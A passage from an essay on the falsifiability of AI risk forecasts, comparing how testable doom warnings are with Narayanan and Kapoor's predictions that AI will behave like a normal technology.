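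Forecasters can also rescue a claim by redefining the event. In 1966 and 1968, American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland, and the conventional explosives in some of the bombs detonated without a nuclear explosion. A defender of Snow could say that some of the bombs had gone off within ten years, as he predicted. Warnings about AI allow similar substitutions. The probability of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is at least as high as that of extinction alone, so quoting the broad figure as the probability that everyone dies can overstate the danger. Later counting a lesser disaster as a successful prediction would repeat what the Ehrlichs did in 2009, when they counted deaths from hunger-related disease.

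Finally, a forecaster may be unable to say what evidence would lower the probability. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, raised this objection in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called the position of people who predict an AI catastrophe unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

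Nobody can reasonably demand the full test, which would be to build a superintelligent AI. Scientists who warned in the 1980s that a nuclear war could darken the sky and ruin harvests supported their claim without a war, by studying smoke from fires and running climate models, though critics disputed each step. Andreessen's question about the danger zone is better because it is a request for this kind of partial evidence. The participants who worried about AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project offered an answer by naming a result for 2030 that would reassure them.

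The fact that nobody can test a warning also doesn't make it false, since the opposite claim is just as untested. Great confidence in a claim that nobody can check should arouse suspicion, however, so Andreessen's challenge weakens the position of someone who puts the risk at 95% much more than that of someone who puts it at 10%. It also weakens his own view, because he dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a "category error", on the grounds that AI is not alive and has no wants, and gave no probability that he was mistaken.

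### Whether sceptics' claims are easier to test

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes what they consider the median outcome. They write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Several of these predictions are specific enough to examine.

| Prediction | What would count against it | What leaves room for argument |
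|---|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections | Repeated wins over skilled teams on the same questions | "Meaningfully", and which tools the people may use |
| The same for persuading people to act against their own interests | Experiments in which AI persuades people to accept real losses more often than skilled humans do | Which losses count |
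| AI will continue to spread slowly through work where mistakes are costly | Rapid adoption in such work | No rate or date |
| Large economic effects will take decades | Sudden automation of much of the economy | No deadline |
| A growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI | Widespread automation without such jobs | No share or date |

The sceptics' predictions about forecasting and persuasion are easier to refute than most warnings of doom. "AI will never outperform skilled forecasters" could be refuted at any time, although no amount of waiting can confirm it. Waiting cannot refute "AI will one day kill everyone". Popper's standard therefore favours the sceptics' claim, which runs the greater risk of being refuted.

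Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these predictions need more precise wording, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for familiar human limits such as impatience. But they say in advance what they would discount. They discuss a persuasion study in which the cost to participants was giving up a £20 bonus to charity, and object that people often donate voluntarily. So if an AI raised more money than professional fundraisers, they could consistently say that it had not persuaded people to act against their self-interest. A critic might find this exclusion convenient, but they published it with the prediction.

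The prediction about economic effects is much harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the productivity benefits of electric power took almost 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. If AI followed the same timetable from the release of ChatGPT, the large gains could arrive in the early 2060s without contradicting their prediction. They name the speed of adoption as a measure to watch and give a starting point from an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They do not say what share, by what year, would change their minds. If they wrote that 30% of working hours by 2030 would show they were wrong, economists could check the claim within four years.

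Their essay also limits the evidence that could count against them. They argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the complicated work that professionals do. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but they write that this tells us remarkably little about whether it could practise law. The argument is reasonable, and it means that high test scores, however many, need not change their view. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly have reasons why no amount of good behaviour by chatbots should reassure anyone, so each pair can explain in advance the evidence that the other side finds most impressive.

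Without probabilities, it is also hard to know how much danger Narayanan and Kapoor accept. "Speculative" could describe a 0.01% risk of catastrophic misalignment or a 5% risk, and these would justify very different policies. If they mean "median outcome" literally, they think there is about an even chance that AI will change the world faster than they describe. To know how much faster, and how likely that is, a reader would need the kind of number they distrust.

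They doubt that evidence will bring the two camps together, but they recommend that governments fund adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design studies jointly. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project was one such collaboration, and the two sides were still far apart at the end of it.
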